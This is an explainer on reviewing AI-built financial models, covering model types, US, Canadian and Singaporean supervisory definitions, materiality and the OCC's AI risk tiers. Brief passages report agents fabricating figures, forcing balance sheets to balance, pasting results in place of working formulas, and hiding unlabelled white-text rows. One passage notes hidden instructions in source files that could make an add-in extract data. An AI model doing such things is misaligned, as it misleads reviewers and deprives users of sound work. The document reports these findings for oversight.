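# Human Review of AI-Built Financial Models: Materiality Classes, Monetary Thresholds and Automated Validation

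## What AI-built financial models are and why they are reviewed

A financial model is a set of calculations that turns data and assumptions into an estimate of a financial quantity, such as the value of a company, the losses on a loan portfolio or the money an insurer must hold against future claims. Banks and insurers rely on these estimates when they lend, set prices, buy companies and report profits. People used to write the models by hand, in spreadsheets or in code. Generative AI systems, which produce text and code from instructions in ordinary language, can now also write them. OpenAI released a test version of its Microsoft Excel add-in in March 2026 and made it available on all its plans in May, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). Anthropic sells a similar add-in, and Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant in Excel.

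An AI-built model is a financial model written wholly or largely by an AI system. The term refers only to how the model was made, so the finished model may be an ordinary workbook with no AI in it. Institutions review these models, as they do models written by people, because an error affects everything that depends on the result, and a workbook with a serious error can look as tidy as a correct one.

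### Three kinds of financial model

All models share a basic structure. *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, will apply from May 2027, divides a model into inputs (data and assumptions), processing that relates the inputs to each other, and results in a form the business can use. The processing differs a good deal between spreadsheet, statistical and actuarial models.

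Spreadsheet models mostly value companies or forecast their accounts. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, describe such a model as a structured account of a company's past and possible futures. It joins the profit and loss statement, the balance sheet and the cash flow statement under assumptions that the user can change. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, list five types in common use. The three-statement model forecasts the linked accounts themselves. A merger model shows what combining two companies does to measures such as earnings per share, and a lender model whether a borrower can service its debts, including in bad conditions. A leveraged buyout model covers a purchase made largely with borrowed money, and shows whether the company can repay the debt and still reward the buyer. The discounted cash flow (DCF) model values a business by adding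 up its future cash flows, each reduced for the time until it arrives:

value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here CF is each year's cash flow and r is the discount rate, which rises with risk. The result is very sensitive to r. If a business will produce $100 million next year and 2% more every year after that, the sum is $100 million ÷ (r − 0.02), which is $1.67 billion at a discount rate of 8% and $1.43 billion at 9%. Overstating the rate by one percentage point therefore lowers the valuation by about $240 million. Krumdick and colleagues report an effect of the same order of magnitude for real deals.

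Statistical models estimate a relationship from past records. To model the probability of default, a bank takes several years of loan records, marks the borrowers who stopped paying, and fits a formula that estimates a new borrower's probability of default from income, debt and payment history. Multiplying this probability by the share of the loan the bank fails to recover gives an expected loss rate. If 4% of borrowers default and the bank recovers half of what they owe, the rate is 2%. Banks use similar reasoning to estimate value at risk for a trading portfolio. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

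Insurers need actuarial models because they collect premiums before they know what the claims will cost. A pricing model multiplies the expected number of claims by the expected cost of each, then adds expenses and a margin. A reserving model estimates what the insurer still owes for events that have already happened. For example, if an insurer usually pays 60% of the eventual cost by the end of the first year and has paid $30 million by then, the estimated total is $50 million and the reserve is $20 million. A capital model estimates how much money the insurer needs to survive a very bad year, such as the worst in 200.

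These categories overlap, since a spreadsheet that calculates a reserve often takes its default rate from a statistical model. Supervisors also differ on what legally counts as a model, and the US agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic. For a reviewer, the category matters less than how soon actual results would reveal an error. A bank can compare yesterday's value at risk with today's loss, but it waits a year or longer to learn whether its default probabilities were right, and some liability insurers wait decades for their last claim. A fund that decides against buying a company because of a valuation may never learn whether the valuation was right. The longer an institution has to wait for results, the more it depends on someone finding the error in the model itself.

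### The AI system, the model and the decision

The phrase "the AI model was wrong" is ambiguous because errors can arise in the AI system that wrote a financial model, in the financial model itself, or in a decision someone made based on its result.

An AI system can misread the request, take a figure from the wrong fiscal year or fill a gap with an invented number. Krumdick and colleagues found fabricated values among otherwise valid results, and balance sheets that balanced only because the system had inserted implausible amounts. Source files can also contain instructions that the user never sees and the system follows. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* warns that testing found scenarios in which such instructions could make the add-in extract sensitive information or modify critical data.

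A financial model can be wrong even if every input is right. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that had to add up the last four quarters of a company's earnings but used a window that was off by one quarter. The quarters were so alike that the answer still matched the expected value. A reviewer who compared only the answers would have passed the model, and the error would have surfaced later, when a quarter turned out unusual. In another case, the agent filled a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows by pasting in correct results it had computed elsewhere. The workbook had no formulas for a reviewer to follow, and its results would not have updated if a user changed the inputs.

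People can also misuse a correct model. A manager may apply default rates estimated on mortgages to credit cards, or treat a central estimate as the worst case. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, states that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if somebody misapplies it.

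An AI system's good record does not show that a particular workbook is sound, because the same system can produce a sound workbook and a faulty one on the same day. Even a carefully reviewed workbook can harm a bank if a user mistakes it for something else.

### How an agent builds a spreadsheet model

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. One task Krumdick and colleagues gave their agents was to model the buyout of Electronic Arts, a video game publisher, at $210 a share with $18 billion of new debt.

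1. The user describes the model and supplies or names the source documents. The Electronic Arts request fixed the price, the terms of the debt and a 25% tax rate. It left the operating forecast to the agent, which had to give a reason for each assumption. A firm can also store its method for a recurring job, such as a DCF, in a file that Copilot then applies, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026).
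2. The agent may first produce a plan. Copilot can list the sheets, ranges, formulas and assumptions that it is going to change, together with questions for the user, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advises users to request such an outline before big edits. A misunderstanding costs least to correct at this stage.
3. The agent collects data, with short commands that find the company's filings and extract figures from them. A person can compare these figures with the originals. A wrong fiscal year is fairly easy to see now and much harder once hundreds of formulas depend on it.
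4. It writes the workbook, typically through a single block of Python code, hundreds of lines long, that creates the whole first version. Someone watching sees little between the empty sheet and the full one.
5. It may inspect the result. Among the systems of early 2026 that Krumdick and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 often opened its finished spreadsheets in an office program to look at them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its access to the screen mainly to look up information.
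6. The user receives the workbook and can trace its formulas, or change an assumption to see whether the result moves. It pays to unhide rows too. One agent had built about 88 hidden rows, unlabelled and in white type, to imitate a function that Excel already has.

The products also include some safeguards. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT for Excel asks for permission before it changes a workbook. Anthropic's add-in asks users to confirm risky operations and warns them before it overwrites data. Microsoft records Copilot's edits in the same list of changes as those of human colleagues. These safeguards give a person the chance to look at an edit, but they do not amount to a review, because a user can approve an agent's request to fill a range of cells without knowing anything about the logic of the formulas. Institutions can also run agents without these safeguards. Krumdick and colleagues instructed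 their agents never to ask questions or wait for a user, and the agents went from request to finished workbook alone. An institution that works this way leaves all of its review until the workbook is finished.

On ten tasks, human experts needed 18.3 hours on average to build a model, while GPT-5.4 needed about 58 minutes and Opus 4.6 about 43. Expert grading took more than two and a half hours a task. AI can therefore produce drafts faster than people can review them, which creates a temptation to review them less. However, Anthropic does not recommend using its add-in for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification, and OpenAI tells users to verify outputs. A practitioner quoted in *AI in Excel the pros and cons*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that agents in Excel do best with a discrete, specific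 task. A request for a complete model instead leaves hundreds of small choices to the agent.

### An invented example

Take an invented bank with $80 billion in total assets. An analyst has an AI agent build a model of expected credit losses, the losses that the bank anticipates on loans it has already made and for which it must set aside a reserve. The loan book is $400 million. From the bank's records the agent derives a loss rate of 2%, so the reserve is

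$400 million × 2% = $8 million.

Suppose the rate should be a tenth higher, at 2.2%. The reserve should then be $8.8 million, so the bank has set aside $0.8 million too little and overstated its profit before tax by the same amount. A misplaced decimal point would cause a larger error. At 0.2%, the reserve would be only $0.8 million, $7.2 million less than the original figure.

The agent may have caused the error by reading a table of losses that stopped before the last recession. The model could also contain a formula that skips the loans added last month. Or the model could be correct, and the finance department could apply the 2% to a different, riskier loan book. The $0.8 million is 10% of the reserve but 0.001% of the bank's assets, so whether it is a large amount depends on which one it is compared with.

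### Model risk and the people who manage it

Model risk is the possibility of loss or other harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. OSFI lists inadequate capital and damage to reputation among the possible consequences. The Federal Reserve expects its guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would include the invented bank.

An institution needs to know which models it has before it can manage their risk. Its central record of them is called a model inventory. OSFI expects the inventory to contain every model that carries more than negligible risk, including models from outside vendors. AI agents make the inventory harder to keep complete. An analyst who can produce a model in an hour may not think of it as something to register, and an unregistered model is unlikely to be reviewed.

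OSFI also defines most of the roles around a model, though it calls the validator a "reviewer". The Federal Reserve's guidance includes a role for internal audit.

| Role | Task | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, builds, tests and documents the model | The analyst who instructed the agent |
| Owner | Coordinates development, use and monitoring | The head of the analyst's team |
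| Validator | Examines design, data, working and results | A specialist who took no part in building it |
| Approver | Authorises use | A senior manager or a committee |
| User | Relies on the result | The finance department, which books the reserve |
| Internal auditor | Evaluates whether the bank's model controls work | An auditor who looks at how thorough the validation was |

OSFI describes the developer as the unit or individual responsible for the model's methodology. An AI agent cannot bear responsibility, so by that description the developer is the person who gave the instructions, even if that person wrote none of the formulas and could not explain some of them. The validator must provide what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective about them and enough standing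 to have them corrected. Internal auditors assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, and generally do not repeat the validation.

Checking, validating and signing off are different tasks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The UK Government's *Verification and validation* defines verification, or checking, as establishing whether a solution complies with its specified design, and validation as establishing whether it addresses the right problem and is likely to meet its users' needs. In the invented bank, a checker confirms that the loan balances add up to $400 million, that the formulas cover every row and that 2% of the total is $8 million. A validator asks where the 2% came from, whether the past loans resemble the present ones and whether the period includes a downturn. The model can pass every check and still fail validation. The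 Federal Reserve notes that US banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need to use it earlier, sound practice is to tell those affected about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor its performance more closely.

Sign-off is the recorded approval of a model by a named person who is accountable for letting others use it. The approver need not repeat the calculations but has to know that somebody competent did the work. British civil servants divide responsibility similarly under the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a guide to the quality of government analysis that grew out of an official review of modelling. In the draft chapter on analysis, an "assurer" goes over the analyst's own checks, adds further verification and validation where needed, and reports errors back. The draft chapter on approval, *Delivery, communication and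 sign-off*, calls for a sign-off process proportionate to the analysis and for evidence of proper review and formal approval, such as the notes of the board meeting that approved it.

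## Which AI-built models fall under supervisory rules

Supervisors expect banks to manage the risk of their models, so a bank first has to decide which of its calculations are models. US banks take the definition from guidance that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued jointly on 17 April 2026. Bankers call it SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The definition does not depend on who or what wrote the model, so on a plain reading the guidance covers an AI-built model if it would cover the same model built by an analyst. A footnote on generative AI makes this easy to misread.

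### The definition in SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies certain kinds of theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

The supervisory rules do not define "complex", so each bank has to decide for itself which models qualify. A loan repayment calculated in one cell is unlikely to qualify, but a workbook that links three financial statements over ten years probably would.

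The theories must be statistical, economic or financial. A regression applies statistical theory. Discounting applies financial theory, because the discount rate is the return investors require for waiting and bearing risk.

The output must be an estimate, meaning a number that can turn out wrong even if every step of the calculation was correct. The share of last month's loans that will default is an estimate, but their total is not, because it is already recorded. A written opinion that a borrower is sound falls outside the definition because it contains no number.

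The agencies also exclude some things by name, beginning with simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". This exclusion applies to the arithmetic, so a workbook is not exempt merely because of its file format. In the invented bank, the sheet that adds up $400 million of loans does simple arithmetic. The sheet that produces the 2% loss rate is harder to classify. Dividing past losses by past lending is also arithmetic, but using the result to predict future losses relies on the statistical assumption that the coming years will resemble the recorded ones. Both sheets may be in the same file, and SR 26-2 leaves open whether the bank should classify the sheet or the file.

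Rule-based processes and software are also excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins "their design or use". For example, a program that blocks payments from frozen accounts is clearly excluded. A program that refuses mortgages above 80% of a house's value also follows a fixed rule, but if the bank chose 80% after a statistical study of its losses, theory underpins the design and the exclusion does not clearly apply.

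In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning system that scores borrowers from their loan records. For any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover, the agencies expect banks to determine the controls through their own risk management and governance practices.

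### The $30 billion mark and the legal status

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. That figure refers to the bank's assets, not the size of the portfolio being modeled. The guidance can therefore cover a model of a $5 million loan portfolio at the invented bank, which has $80 billion in assets. It generally does not cover a model of a $5 billion portfolio at a bank with $20 billion in assets.

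A bank below the mark may still come within the guidance if it has significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because it does business beyond traditional community banking. AI agents could make this exception matter more. A small bank whose analysts generate hundreds of models a year has much more model risk than one would expect from its balance sheet, and the agencies list the prevalence of models among their criteria.

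SR 26-2 is guidance with no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. However, a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. If a bank never validates its credit loss model, for example, examiners cannot object merely because it ignored the guidance. But if the model leaves the reserve so low that the bank misreports its capital, they can act on the misreporting.

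The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The Federal Reserve's text omits "alone", but given the footnote, the practical difference is probably small.

### What changed from the 2011 guidance

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The older definition was wider, covering quantitative methods that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. The agencies added the word "complex" and removed mathematical theories and the reference to techniques and assumptions. A spreadsheet that applied a mathematical technique to data could count as a model under the old wording but may not under the new one.

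The explicit exclusions and the $30 billion mark are also new. The question of whether a chatbot was a model did not arise in 2011, but the wording from that year was broad enough for banks to apply it to generative AI later.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew several related documents at the same time, including its own model risk handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. It had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. These changes leave more decisions to the banks. A bank that used to record every substantial spreadsheet as a model now has grounds to remove some from its inventory, while AI agents are making such spreadsheets easier to produce.

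### The AI system and the model it writes

SR 26-2 does not cover agents such as Copilot or ChatGPT for Excel, because they are generative AI, but it may cover the workbooks they produce. A workbook that estimates default rates by regression, for example, meets the definition of a model whether an agent or an analyst built it.

This is an interpretation of the text, since the agencies do not discuss models written by AI. The definition supports it because it describes what a method does with data, regardless of where the method came from. The footnote also supports it by confirming that the agencies' principles apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models. Even without the footnote, an agent that writes workbooks would fit the definition poorly, because the agent produces formulas and code, and only those formulas produce the estimates.

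The reason for excluding agents does not seem to extend to the models they build. The agencies may hesitate to set principles for a technology that changes every few months, but a finished regression does not change when the vendor updates the agent. Its coefficients stay the same until someone re-estimates them, and a validator can examine them with the usual methods.

The reading is less certain when the AI system remains part of the calculation. For example, an agent might re-estimate a default model every month and choose the variables again each time, or a workbook cell might call a language model to classify each borrower's industry for use in a formula. SR 26-2 has no rule for such mixtures. The agencies count input quality among the sources of a model's risk, so a bank could reasonably treat the formula as a model and the language model's output as an input that needs its own checks.

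An AI-built model also differs from one that a bank buys. The agencies note that a vendor may withhold its product's code, data or method. With an AI-built workbook, the bank has every formula but may have no record of why the agent chose them. A validator at the invented bank could see that the agent used eight years of losses but might be unable to find out why it left out the ninth.

The bank still has to decide how to control the agent itself. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out their concerns about agentic AI on their own. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), describes the framework as aimed mainly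 at generative and agentic systems. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, notes in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that AI coding assistants may warrant treatment as higher-risk tools, depending on the data they can reach and change. That treatment would reflect the assistant's access to the bank's systems and would not establish whether its formulas are right.

### Canada's broader definition

OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, chose a broad definition of "model" for Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. A model is any application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions, or of statistical techniques, that processes input data to generate results. The definition expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

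The guideline's definition of a model does not include the word "complex" or require the results to be estimates, and it allows expert judgement in place of a formal theory. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and it has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold.

The two systems therefore sort models at different stages. An American bank can exclude a spreadsheet from the rules once it concludes that the spreadsheet is simple arithmetic, however much money depends on it. A Canadian bank will more often accept that the spreadsheet is a model and then rate its risk, and a spreadsheet with a low rating may need very little review. This creates more paperwork, but someone has to consider what would happen if the spreadsheet were wrong.

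E-23 may also cover the agent. The agent uses AI methods to process input data (a request and a set of company filings) and generate a result (the workbook), which is close to OSFI's wording. On that reading, a Canadian bank would have two models to consider, the agent and the workbook, each with its own risks.

### Four test cases

Applying both definitions to particular models shows where they agree. The classifications below are readings of the two texts, not rulings by a supervisor.

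| AI-built model or AI use | SR 26-2 | Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow spreadsheet | Probably inside, if complex | Inside |
| Default regression | Inside | Inside |
| Language model asked directly for a valuation | Outside | Inside |
| Insurer's reserving script | Fits the definition, but most insurers are outside the guidance | Inside |

The discounted cash flow spreadsheet is the hardest of these under the US text. Every cell adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, so a bank could call the whole thing simple arithmetic. That description suits some discounting. If a contract promises $5 million at the end of each of the next three years and fixes the discount rate at 5%, the value is

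$5 million/1.05 + $5 million/1.05² + $5 million/1.05³ = $13.6 million,

and nobody has estimated anything. In a company valuation, by contrast, someone has to forecast the cash flows and derive the discount rate from a theory of what investors demand. The result is an estimate that rests on financial theory, and a workbook of the usual size is complex by most standards. The better reading puts it inside. A private equity firm that builds the same workbook faces no such question, because the guidance is for banking organisations.

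The default regression is straightforward. Suppose an agent writes code that fits a formula to past loans, and the fitted formula is

probability of default = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −4 + 5 × (debt payments ÷ income).

A borrower who spends 20% of income on debt has a 4.7% probability of default, and one who spends 40% has an 11.9% probability. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it is not an excluded rule-based process, because the numbers −4 and 5 come from statistical theory. Its status does not depend on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The agent's role may well affect the risk, however, since the agencies recognise that a developer's judgement shapes the data, assumptions and method, and the agent may have exercised much of that judgement here.

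If an analyst instead gives a language model a company's accounts and asks what the company is worth, the language model itself produces the estimate. There is no separate model to classify, and the footnote excludes the language model. Oddly, the guidance probably covers a valuation workbook built by the language model, which the bank can inspect, but does not cover the direct estimate, which is harder to inspect. The agencies still expect the bank to find suitable controls, so the exclusion is not a reason to prefer the direct estimate. OSFI's definition avoids this inconsistency by including AI methods.

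The reserving script estimates what an insurer still owes by scaling up the claims paid so far, based on the share usually paid by the same point in past years. That share is a statistical estimate, so a script that combines enough such estimates fits the US definition. But state regulators, not the three banking agencies, supervise most American insurers, which SR 26-2 does not address. In Canada, OSFI supervises both banks and insurers, and the script falls under E-23.

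### What governs the excluded spreadsheets

A spreadsheet that does not meet the definition of a model can still cause serious errors. If the hypothetical bank's spreadsheet for totaling loans omits $20 million of them, the reserve is $0.4 million too low, even though the loss rate is correct and a validator has approved it.

Other rules cover this sheet because its total ends up in the accounts. Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures a company uses to make sure its published accounts are reliable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of US listed companies must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies the external auditor must also give an opinion on them. Many companies organise this work with a framework from COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies. The framework covers the general control environment, risk assessment,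 individual controls, information flow and monitoring of whether the controls work.

A suitable control for the adding-up sheet would be to have someone who did not prepare it compare its total with the bank's ledger each month. This would reveal the missing $20 million whether a person or an agent had written the formula. Without such a control, the bank may have to report a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will not prevent or detect a material error in the accounts. A bank can have a material weakness before any error has occurred, because the test is based on what could go wrong.

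Financial reporting controls apply when a number enters the accounts, whereas SR 26-2 applies based on the method that produced it. The default regression falls under both if its output feeds the credit loss reserve. A valuation for a takeover that the bank decides against may never enter the accounts. If it doesn't, and the bank also regards the workbook as simple arithmetic, neither the model guidance nor the financial reporting controls will catch an error in it.

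Many institutions cover that remainder with an internal policy on end-user computing, the industry term for spreadsheets, small databases and scripts that staff build outside the IT department. The policy typically requires staff to register important files, limit who can edit them, keep old versions and have a colleague test any change. Much of this depends on the author knowing the file. An agent can rewrite hundreds of formulas in one edit, and the employee who requested the edit may be unable to explain them to the colleague who tests it. A bank could adapt its policy by having staff record which files an agent wrote or changed, and by requiring a test of the whole file after each of the agent's edits.

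### The request for information on AI

In April the OCC announced that all three agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. A request for information invites comments and evidence but imposes no rules, though agencies often use the responses to decide whether to write some. In June a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned.

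The agencies seem not to have issued their joint request on AI by mid-November, seven months after announcing it. It does not appear in the OCC's *2026 news releases*, which run to 18 November, or its *2026 bulletins*, which run to 13 November. Both lists include the agencies' joint September consultation on third-party risk, so the AI request would probably have appeared there too. The FDIC has published its own request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

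The exclusion in SR 26-2 has not kept generative AI out of bank supervision. When the agencies published the guidance, the president of the American Bankers Association told the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that in many cases banks' use of AI "is evaluated under this framework". Unnamed sources in CNA's report also listed model risk management among the existing frameworks the agencies were relying on for AI. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the exclusion, unless examiners apply the guidance's principles informally or the speakers meant other kinds of AI.

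By October, the three agencies were asking banks more specific questions about how they limit and monitor AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and whether humans remain involved in the important ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The article describes these inquiries mainly as a cybersecurity matter, but a bank that lets agents write its credit models should expect similar questions. To answer them, it will need records of what the agents did.

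## What makes a model material

After a bank decides which of its calculations are models, it has to decide how much each one matters. SR 26-2 calls this materiality. The bank cannot review a forecast of canteen spending as thoroughly as a credit loss reserve, and supervisors do not expect it to. OSFI in Canada, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the OCC's examiners also weigh other factors, so the same AI-built workbook can rank higher in one scheme than in another.

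### Exposure and purpose in SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the two other agencies derive a model's materiality from its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's business decisions. It tends to be greater when the model affects a larger portfolio, and a bank can measure it using figures such as portfolio size. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and assessing it takes judgement. The agencies say that models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks generally carry greater risk.

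The guidance has no formula for combining exposure and purpose, but its wording suggests taking the higher of the two ratings. A bank may deem a model immaterial based on its exposure *and* purpose, whereas a high rating on exposure *or* purpose is enough to warrant more rigorous oversight. Suppose a bank scores each from 1 to 5, and a workbook for a regulatory filing on a tiny portfolio gets 1 for exposure and 5 for purpose. Averaging the scores would put the workbook at 3, in the middle of the range, while taking the higher score would put it at 5.

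SR 26-2 also sets no dollar threshold for material exposure. This fits the OCC's general policy on guidance, which describes numerical thresholds as "exemplary only", according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. Each bank therefore has to set its own threshold, and these will differ. The $400 million loan book in the running example is 0.5% of the invented bank's $80 billion in assets, but it would be 40% of a $1 billion bank's assets.

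The agencies link a model's materiality to how thoroughly developers test it, how rigorous its validation is, and how often the bank reports on its performance.

### Inherent risk

A model can be highly material and still be unlikely to go wrong, so the agencies assess inherent risk separately from materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of the available data. It rises with the number of assumptions and how critical they are. The bank then considers inherent risk in the context of materiality to judge overall model risk.

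For example, suppose the invented bank uses a model with forty assumptions to value a $2 million derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The credit loss model has one main assumption, the 2% loss rate, and produces a reserve of $8 million. A 40% error in the derivative's value and a 10% error in the reserve would each come to $0.8 million. The derivative model is more likely to be badly wrong, but a much smaller percentage error in the credit loss model would produce the same dollar error.

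The inherent risk of an AI-built model is easy to underestimate because the agent fills gaps in the request with its own assumptions. A bank that rates a credit loss model's risk from the three assumptions in the request may miss twenty more that the agent added to the workbook.

### Immaterial models and aggregate risk

A bank can do much less to manage a model it deems immaterial. According to the agencies, it may need only to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material later. If the invented bank starts to advertise a small loan product and the portfolio grows from $10 million to $1 billion, the bank should rate the workbook that estimates the portfolio's losses again, even if the workbook hasn't changed.

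The agencies also describe assessing model risk in aggregate as sound practice. Models can depend on each other, or share assumptions, data or methods, so one mistake can affect several of them. Suppose the invented bank has ten credit loss workbooks like the one in the running example, each with an $8 million reserve, and the agent built all ten from a table of losses that stops before the last recession. If every reserve is $0.8 million too low, the bank is short by $8 million, even though someone rating the workbooks separately would class each one as small.

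Dependence can also spread an error to different kinds of decisions. If the bank uses the same default rate to set reserves and to price new loans, a rate that is too low leaves it with too little in reserve and too little income from the borrowers who will cause the losses.

### Canada's risk rating

In Guideline E-23, OSFI expects each institution to give its models a risk rating based on quantitative and qualitative factors. The quantitative factors include the importance, size and growth of the portfolio the model covers. The qualitative ones include business use, complexity, level of autonomy, reliability of the input data, effects on customers and regulatory risk. The rating determines how intensively the institution manages the model.

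A Canadian rating combines what the US agencies divide between materiality and inherent risk. A single rating is easier to use, because a manager can look up the required review from it alone, but it doesn't show the reason for the rating. A simple model of a large portfolio and a complex model of a small one may both be rated "medium", although they need different kinds of review. A validator mostly has to question the main assumption in the simple model, but has to go through the calculations in the complex one.

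OSFI also considers effects on customers, which the US agencies do not mention in their account of materiality. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly rejects a thousand creditworthy applicants harms them immediately, but under the US definition this counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs someone money. Including autonomy matters for AI because it will raise the rating of an agent that re-estimates a default model every month, but not that of a finished workbook that changes only when a person edits it.

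### Singapore's test for AI

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would assess materiality by impact, complexity and reliance, according to *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), Mondo Visione's copy of the MAS announcement. The consultancy Waystone explains these dimensions in *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Impact covers effects on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity includes opaque models and data problems. Reliance is the extent to which critical decisions or customer outcomes depend on the AI.

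Institutions would assess both inherent and residual materiality under the proposal, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. In risk management, "inherent" usually refers to risk before any controls and "residual" to risk after them. An AI system that drafts loan decisions might have high inherent materiality but moderate residual materiality if an officer examines every draft.

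MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, including the risk assessment, from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and staff capabilities by 7 October 2028.

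The final assessment may differ from the proposed one. *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the potential consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy among the factors. Consequences correspond closely to impact, and autonomy overlaps with reliance, but an institution should check the final text before basing a rating system on the three original headings. The article adds that basic policies suffice where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, as with proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting require closer scrutiny.

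Because the guidelines are about AI, they apply differently to AI-built models than E-23 does. A finished workbook with ordinary formulas contains no AI and would seem to fall outside them. The institution would instead assess its use of an agent to write the workbook, which the guidelines do cover.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its framework on 4 November 2026 with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is a resource for the OCC's own examiners and creates no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their AI. Mayer Brown points out that its wording is also permissive, often stating that a bank "may" document or "could" consider something.

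An examiner also cannot formally criticise a bank merely for departing from the framework. According to Crowell & Moring, a formal criticism known as a "matter requiring attention" now requires either an actual violation of banking or related law or an imprudent practice that poses material financial risk. Banks still have good reason to read the framework, because the OCC has told examiners to adapt their reviews to the materiality of each use of AI, and the framework describes how examiners might judge that materiality.

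The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC says a bank may classify its uses of AI by their consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency" (the extent to which the system decides and acts in place of a person), instead of by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

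There is a reasonable objection to ignoring sophistication, which is that people may find errors in a complex system harder to notice. The OCC partly allows for this through its more detailed factors. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, lists them in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026):

- the consequence of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it
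- the impact on customers and the financial impact
- the system's autonomy and the scope of its permissions
- the sensitivity of the data
- explainability, which is whether a person can trace an output to its reasons
- provenance, which includes whether the system comes from an outside vendor
- interdependencies with other systems

A bank may assess each use before it begins and again after a material change. The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with their profiles and examples. It has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

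| Tier | Profile | Example uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with little or no possibility of reversal; high financial or customer impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud; market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries much weight in a decision; a person monitors it and can intervene; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
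| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No exposure to customer or financial data; no direct action; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general questions from employees |

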